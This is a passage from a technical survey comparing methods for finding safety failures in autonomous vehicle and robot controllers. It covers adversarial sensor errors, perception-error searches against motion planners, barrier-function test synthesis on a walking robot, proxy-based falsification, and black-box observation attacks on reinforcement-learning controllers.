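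Runway taxiing fits these conditions well, because near the left edge the correct action is always to steer right. The truck scene does not, because if the box contains states on both sides of the middle, some need a left turn and others a right turn, so no filter can choose one action that suits them all.

The taxiing test used images of 8 × 16 values and an attack limit of 0.021. If the values run from 0 to 1, this is about five of the 255 brightness levels in an ordinary image. The attacker knew the network and used its gradients to push the estimate towards a chosen false state. From the same starting state, the aircraft left the runway without the filter but stayed on it with the filter. Each step took 0.032 seconds to calculate, within the 0.1 seconds available.

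Rober and colleagues also sampled 100,000 trajectories to check their theorem. Each started from a different state inside the first box, but all used the same control actions, with random disturbances and a correction that moved the state back into the current box when necessary. The samples covered the true states consistent with one sequence of attacked images, rather than 100,000 different attacks.

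GUARDIAN is the only repair described here that was tested against deliberately chosen sensor errors while running, and its theorem covers every attack within ε that meets the conditions. Its weak point is that it assumes a known limit on the estimator's normal error. The failure maps showed large errors on unaltered images when little of the runway was in view or TaxiNet misidentified a marking as the centreline. A limit wide enough to include these errors could make the box too large for the proof, but a narrower limit would exclude them.

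GUARDIAN reacts only to the latest observation, so a tester could treat the controller and filter as one static controller and run the query-based search on it. The aircraft's motion is nonlinear, so the tester would first need a linear model with bounds on its error.

### From rendered images to real cameras

All these networks were tested on the kind of images they had been trained on or adapted to. TaxiNet was trained on images from the X-Plane flight simulator, and the aircraft taxied in the same simulator during testing. The indoor network's training and test scenes came from the same collection of scanned buildings. Miao and colleagues adapted their two detection networks to CARLA images before testing them in CARLA. Images from a real camera would differ from these simulated ones, which could cause errors beyond those the tests found. The difference could also remove some failures,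 for instance if a real runway marking were more worn than the rendered one.

Simulators are better suited to explaining failures than to estimating how often they occur. They can change one feature, such as a runway marking, the colour of a wall or the time of day, while the rest of the scene stays the same. Chakraborty and Bansal used such changes to establish what had caused the networks' errors. The size of an unsafe region is not a failure rate, however. The 25.75% for the taxiing aircraft is a share of the mapped states, many of them close to the edge of the runway or pointing away from the centreline, where a normally taxiing aircraft would seldom be.

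A simulator can also render exactly the same image each time the camera returns to a state, and the guarantee behind the query-based search depends on this repeatability. Outdoors, the light changes between two photographs taken from the same spot. Near a decision boundary, where the truck network's output changes most sharply, a slight difference in the image could reverse the command.

Chakraborty and colleagues list their reliance on accurate simulators as a limitation and note that real measurements could replace the simulated ones, though the hardware is expensive and the tests may be dangerous. Taking real measurements for a map with a million grid points would be a huge amount of work. A scenario like the one with the truck needs only about 28 images, so a tester could place a stationary car at each queried position, photograph the truck and compare the network's commands on the real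 images with those from the simulation. The tester would need to measure the camera's errors separately to find out whether the camera on a moving car could ever produce an image that belongs to a position 17 centimetres to one side, and do so at the steps where the scenario requires it.

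## Other test generators: barrier functions, black-box search and injected errors

Photographs taken from a stationary car would test a network on real images, but they would not test a moving vehicle. Akella, Ahmadi and colleagues (2023), in *Barrier-Based Test Synthesis for Safety-Critical Systems Subject to Timed Reach-Avoid Specifications*, went further and ran computed tests on a walking robot. Like Yang and Ozay, they derive their tests from a model of the plant, but they never query the controller. They argue that the difficulty of a task does not depend on which controller attempts it, so one calculation should supply tests for all of them. Several other methods do without the plant's equations and rely on simulation. (Figures without a named source are again calculated, from published numbers or from the assumptions given with them.)

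### Placing obstacles with barrier functions

The robot has to reach a goal within a time limit and avoid obstacles throughout. Akella and colleagues describe both tasks with control barrier functions. Such a function gives every state a number, which is negative exactly where the state breaks the requirement. For an obstacle, the number h_safe can be the gap between the robot and the obstacle's edge. The robot stays safe if its controller always obeys the rule

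rate of change of h_safe ≥ −α(h_safe),

where α is zero at zero and rises from there. The permitted speed of approach therefore shrinks with the gap and reaches zero at the edge. A second function, h_goal, rises as the robot gets closer to its goal.

The tester controls d, for example the positions of the obstacles. At the current state, the calculation has two layers:

1. For each d, find the actions that obey the safety rule, and among them the one that raises h_goal fastest.
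2. Choose the d for which this best progress is smallest.

If some d leaves no action that obeys the rule, it gets the lowest possible score, and the tester chooses it.

Suppose a robot can move at up to 1 metre per second in any direction, its goal lies far to the east, and α allows it to close a gap of h metres at up to h metres per second. An obstacle due east with its edge 0.5 metres away limits the robot's eastward speed to 0.5 metres per second. The same obstacle 60 degrees to one side does not slow it, because driving east at full speed closes that gap at only 0.5 metres per second. The tester therefore puts the obstacle due east and as close as possible.

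Without further limits, the calculation puts the obstacle on top of the robot. Akella and colleagues ran it from 1,000 random states of a simulated wheeled robot, and it reached the lowest possible score every time. The obstacle overlaps the robot in the examples they show, and in a second example, on a grid, it covers the goal. These tests are as uninformative as the hopeless starts that Chou and colleagues wanted to exclude, and the scoring rule favours them. Akella and colleagues remove them by restricting where obstacles may go, depending on the robot's state and the time.

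Their main theorem guarantees that a hardest test exists at every state if the state and the test have bounded ranges, the barrier functions are smooth and the plant's motion depends linearly on the control. The test parameter d can also change the plant to imitate a failing motor or extra friction. The method does not choose sensor errors.

Akella and colleagues acknowledge that "hardest" refers only to the current moment. An obstacle that blocks the direct path now may push the robot onto an open route, while a less obstructive one might have let it drive into a dead end. They also give a version that looks several steps ahead for plants with finitely many actions. With the five actions of their grid example, ten steps allow 9.8 million action sequences for each obstacle position. As printed, this version checks safety only at the last step, so it would accept a sequence that passes through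 an obstacle on the way.

### Two runs with a walking robot

In the physical trial, a four-legged robot had to cross an area 5 metres square while two other robots tried to block its path. It had to stay at least 0.3 metres from the centre of each. Akella and colleagues modelled the walking robot as a point that can change its velocity instantly, and they allowed the blocking robots to stand only at the corners of the grid square that the walking robot occupied. They computed the positions beforehand and sent the blocking robots from one to the next as the walking robot moved between squares.

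They ran the trial twice. In both runs, the walking robot tried to cut corners between squares while a blocking robot was moving to the same corner. About 20 seconds in, the walking robot reacted too slowly and briefly came closer to the blocking robot than the 0.3-metre limit. It then recovered, and later attempts to cut corners reduced the gap without breaking the limit.

The trial shows that a test computed from a very simple model can expose a fault in a real machine, here a slow reaction to moving obstacles. Akella and colleagues report no runs with randomly moving obstacles for comparison, so the trial does not show that the computed positions were harder than others. It also does not show that a better controller would have kept its distance, because the safety rule in the calculation treats each obstacle as stationary, and an action that satisfies the rule may still be unsafe when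 the obstacle is approaching. Akella and colleagues suggest adding the obstacles' motion to the state, which would remove this gap but would make the model larger.

### Small perception errors that make a planner crash

*Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors* needs no plant equations, but it does need a driving simulator, a planner that accepts altered lists of detected objects, and a score for perception quality. It searches for the errors that score best but still cause a collision. At each moment, an error can shift a detected vehicle's position, change its orientation or remove the vehicle from the list.

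Small random errors rarely cause a crash, so the search starts with a large one, deleting every detection of one vehicle for the whole run. If the planner then collides, the search shortens the deletion period by repeated halving until the collision only just occurs. In a second stage, it restores some of the missing detections with small random errors and keeps each change that raises the score and preserves the collision.

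The test system consisted of a simulated detector output, a simple tracker and one of two planners. Before the search, the researchers adjusted the system until it passed 100 runs per scenario with typical detector errors. They drew these errors from a model fitted to the detector's mistakes on nuScenes, a public collection of recorded drives. The search still found a collision in each of the five scenarios. The table shows the results when the search maximised the nuScenes detection score, which combines detection accuracy with errors in position, heading and other properties.

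| Scenario | Missed detections | Mean position error | Score (1 is perfect) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following a car in lane | 148 of 475 | 6 cm | 0.81 |
| Following a car that overtakes | 67 of 682 | under 1 cm | 0.94 |
| Overtaking a parked car | 22 of 728 | 10 cm | 0.96 |
| Right turn at a junction | 27 of 627 | 2 cm | 0.97 |
| Left turn across traffic | 1 of 390 | 6 cm | 0.98 |

Most of these scores were better than 99% of the real detector's scores on nuScenes. The score averages over the whole run, but the errors mostly occur when the car is close to the vehicle it hits. Lane following needed by far the most missed detections, probably because the planner only has to adjust the car's speed.

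Each error also looked plausible on its own, since the fitted error model gave it a higher likelihood than at least 95% of the detector's actual errors. But a likelihood is a density, and the probability of a failure also depends on how many similar error sequences cause it. When the researchers added small random changes to the errors, the collisions soon disappeared while the perception scores stayed high. The dangerous sequences are therefore isolated, and their total probability is hard to compute. The 100 clean runs per scenario rule out only failure rates above about 3%, at 95% confidence.

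This search can handle a controller with memory because it always runs the complete system. In Wang and colleagues' stop-sign experiments, a tracker protected the car from missed detections. In contrast, this search used the tracker to mislead the planner by shifting each successive detection a little further.

The same runs also help show, without computing D, that the collisions were avoidable. The search computes the other vehicles' motion once and keeps it fixed, and the planner had already passed each scenario with ordinary errors, so some sequence of actions avoids the collision against that traffic. The argument fails if the other drivers can react, because a driver who responds to the car's evasive action might still force a collision. According to the paper, fixing the traffic made very little difference in these five scenarios, which involve little interaction.

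### Searching with a cheaper copy of the controller

Simulation becomes expensive when the controller is slow. Shi, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Safety Violations of AI-Enabled Control Systems*, replace the neural-network controller during most of the search with a proxy, a short program that imitates it. For a car that has to follow a road, the whole proxy is

steering = 0.207 × heading error − 0.313 × distance from centreline − 0.272.

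Their tool, Synthify, fits these coefficients automatically and searches for a violation with the proxy in control. It then reruns any violating scenario with the original network in control. If the network stays safe, Synthify adjusts the proxy to match the network better in that situation. "Synthesis" here means constructing the proxy, not computing what the environment can force.

Shi and colleagues compared Synthify with Ψ-TaLiRo on eight systems with neural-network controllers. Both tools chose inputs within fixed ranges and added no sensor error. In 50 attempts per system, Synthify found a violation every time, while Ψ-TaLiRo found one in 54.5% of attempts on average. Ψ-TaLiRo never found a violation in three of the systems, including a line of eight cars that had to keep safe distances. On the other five, Synthify took 2.6 seconds on average to find a violation, compared with 33.2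 seconds for Ψ-TaLiRo.

Most of that difference in time comes from one system, a line of four cars, on which Synthify averaged 1 second and the other tool 129 seconds. Without that system, Synthify's advantage falls from about 13 times to about 3. The eight systems were also known to be faulty, because Shi and colleagues chose them from a set of 15 by leaving out the seven whose controllers had never failed in earlier experiments. The success rates therefore describe how quickly the tools find faults that exist, and indicate little about how the tools perform when faults are rare.

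Synthify also spreads its effort over the parts of a requirement. The road-following car must not stray too far left or right, or turn too far either way, which makes four parts. Ψ-TaLiRo kept finding violations of the same two. Synthify selects one part at a time, at random in 90% of cases and otherwise the part that has come closest to failing. It found violations of 83.9% of all parts on average, against 35.3% for Ψ-TaLiRo. When Shi and colleagues switched this selection off, Synthify still succeeded in every attempt but covered only 46% of the parts. When they instead removed the proxy, which also saves time, the success rate dropped to 51.7%.

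Every violation Synthify reports is real in the simulator, because the original network produced it. Synthify does not determine whether another controller could have avoided it. A linear proxy might also help Yang and Ozay's method, since it supplies the simple formula for π needed to compute the closed-loop sets Bₖ. A tester could compute these sets for the proxy and check the resulting scenarios on the real controller. However, the proxy would be least reliable near a decision boundary, where many violations under sensor noise begin.

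### Perturbing what a learned controller observes

*Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (Fan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) also studies sensor errors. Safe reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error to earn a reward while keeping a measured safety cost below a limit. The paper investigates whether an attacker with no access to the controller can raise that cost by making bounded changes to its observations. The attacker has only recordings of safe behaviour and a simulated version of the task, and cannot even test how the controller responds to chosen observations.

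They tested car and drone controllers on five simulated tasks, each with three limits on the size of the perturbations. In 12 of these 15 conditions, their perturbations did more damage than every alternative with the same access, including random perturbations. In seven of the 12, they also did more damage than methods that could use the controller's internal estimates of reward and cost. Keeping a controller's code secret is therefore weak protection if recordings of its task are public.

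A run that ends early in a crash can have a lower total cost than a long run with many minor violations. When run length changes, Fan and colleagues therefore also count violations per step and early endings. They compare each result with unperturbed runs to separate the effect of the errors from the controller's ordinary failures. A small increase in cost would not show that the controller is robust, since a different perturbation might do more harm.

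Among the defences tested, training the controller to keep its actions steady under small changes in its observations reduced the damage, but training it on attacked observations helped only inconsistently. The first defence cannot remove the jump between going left and going right that an obstacle forces on a controller.

### Measuring average effects instead of worst cases

An engineer may want to know which kinds of perception error are most harmful in general, rather than which sequence of errors causes a crash. Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2026) answer this in *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* by simulating a self-driving car at a crossing without traffic lights. They alter the information passed from perception to control, so the results do not depend on a particular camera or detector. Of their 18,356 simulations, 9,661 had injected errors and 8,695 did not.

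They injected six kinds of error, which they call hallucinations. Five significantly increased the odds of a collision: missed objects, blind regions, objects that do not exist, delayed information and angular drift. The sixth, linear drift, significantly reduced the smallest distance to other vehicles but did not significantly increase the odds of a collision.

With so many runs, even a modest effect can be statistically significant. If 10% of normal runs ended in a collision and the runs with errors were divided equally among the six kinds, an increase of about 1.6 percentage points in the collision rate would be significant at the usual 5% level. Significance alone therefore does not show which errors are more dangerous, and the effect sizes are specific to this crossing and to how Nascimento and colleagues generated the errors.

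The result for linear drift also does not rule out a dangerous worst case. An error that rarely causes a collision on average can still cause one if it occurs at the wrong moment. In the planner experiment's left turn, for example, one missed detection and position errors of a few centimetres were enough. Adversarial search looks for such moments, while random injection estimates how much the error matters when its timing is random.

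Two of the six kinds are errors that some of the other methods cannot represent. The planner search can move and delete real vehicles but cannot add false ones. Yang and Ozay's sensor rule cannot represent delayed information because the observation depends only on the present state. A tester could add the previous state to the plant, but even a one-step delay would double the number of state variables.

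### The methods compared

| Method | Access needed | What it varies | Guarantee | Reported cost | Was the failure avoidable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and Ozay | Plant and sensor model, queries to a static controller | Disturbance and bounded sensor error | Every violation found is real in the model | 21 seconds to 69 minutes per numerical example | With exact sensing, if the run starts outside D |
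| Akella and colleagues | Plant model, barrier functions, current state | Obstacles or changes to the plant | Hardest test at the current state | One optimisation per state, no times given | Not established for moving obstacles |
| *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors* | Simulator, planner that accepts altered detections | Missed, shifted or turned objects | The collision occurs in simulation | Repeated simulations of each scenario | Yes, against fixed traffic |
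| Shi and colleagues | Simulator, controller that can be run | System inputs | The original controller reproduces the violation | 2.6 seconds per violation on five systems | Unknown |
| Fan and colleagues | Recordings of safe runs, simulated version of the task | Bounded observation error | None | Training before the test, then a calculation at each step | Judged by comparison with unperturbed runs |
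| Nascimento and colleagues | Simulator with access to perception output | Six kinds of perception error | Statistical, for the simulated crossing | 18,356 simulations | Unknown for any single run |

If a method in the table finds no failures, that does not prove the system is safe. We also can't directly compare how much computation the methods need, because the systems differ and a simulation can take anything from a fraction of a second to many minutes.

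### When a plant model is worth building

A plant model saves the most time when each simulation is slow and the failure depends on a long, well-timed sequence of errors. Yang and Ozay's search for the collision between two cars took 29 minutes, about as long as two of S-TaLiRo's simulations of the same system. Two simulations give any black-box method little information. A proxy like Synthify's could shorten each simulation, but a controller that makes yes-or-no choices, such as which car goes first, is hard to approximate with a few linear formulas.

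For fast controllers, the case for synthesis-guided testing is weaker than S-TaLiRo's failures suggest. The planner search starts with a large error and then shrinks it, and the same approach would work on the swerving vehicle with the rule that switches at 10. From (10.3, 17) with no disturbance, the vehicle is certain to crash after alternating between left and right for nine steps. Independent random errors of up to 1 produce this sequence about once in 30 million runs, while errors of up to 3 produce it about once in 3,600. The tester can then shrink each error separately as long as the vehicle still turns the same way, and all of them end up within the permitted limit of 1. At the 0.42 seconds per run that S-TaLiRo needed on this example, 3,600 runs take about 25 minutes. Yang and Ozay's search took 24 seconds, but it required someone to write the plant and sensor models first.

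A tester can also use the model to check whether a violation was avoidable, and simulation cannot fully replace it for this purpose. A single safe run shows that the violation was avoidable against one fixed sequence of disturbances, while D covers disturbances that respond to the controller. A tester can also apply D to violations that a black-box tool has found, as Chou and colleagues did with violations found by S-TaLiRo. Combining D with a black-box tool puts no restriction on the controller's memory.

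Black-box search is the better choice for a complete driving system with a tracker, for a strongly nonlinear plant, and for errors, such as delays and detections of nonexistent objects, that would enlarge the model. It is also the sensible first step when an obvious disturbance might be enough to cause a failure. Full braking by the lead car was more effective against the cruise controllers than the computed disturbance, and a constant sensor offset made one of the swerving rules fail. Such tests take a few simulations. If they find no failures, and a missed failure would be serious, building a plant model is easier to justify.

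### What a physical test would have to measure

The walking-robot trial used tests computed from a plant model, but the tester chose only obstacle positions. Fan and colleagues also report running their attack on a physical mobile robot. In that trial, the attacker chose the observation errors but computed them from learned models rather than known equations of motion. Yang and Ozay propose computing a scenario backwards from an unsafe set and executing it with chosen sensor errors, which neither trial did.

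A physical test of such a scenario would need an independent measurement of the vehicle's true state, for example from cameras around the test area. The difference between the true state and the observation gives the sensor error at each step. The difference between the vehicle's actual movement and the model's prediction gives the disturbance plus any model error. If either difference exceeds its bound, the run no longer tests the scenario, even if it ends in a crash.

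A fixed script would probably fail because the last sets in the hand calculation for the swerving vehicle were far too narrow for anyone to place a real vehicle inside them. The tester would have to measure the position at every step and choose the next error accordingly. This allows much more leeway in where the vehicle starts, since the controller fails from many more starts than the search finds. The tester would also have to record each observation and action to check that the controller responds in motion as it did on the test bench.

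Most testers would add the sensor error in software, between the real sensor and the controller. A crash would then confirm that the vehicle moves as the model predicts and that the controller fails when it receives the altered observations. It would not show whether the real sensor could ever produce those observations. Checking that requires long recordings of the sensor's errors in the order they occurred.

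The tester also needs comparison runs from the same start, some without added errors and some with random errors of the same size. A small number is enough if the effect is strong. If the computed errors caused a crash in eight of ten runs and random errors in none of ten, the chance of a result that lopsided would be about 1 in 2,800 if the type of error made no difference. The tester could then replay the recorded errors and disturbances with a different controller. If that controller passed, the crash would have been avoidable even with those sensor errors.
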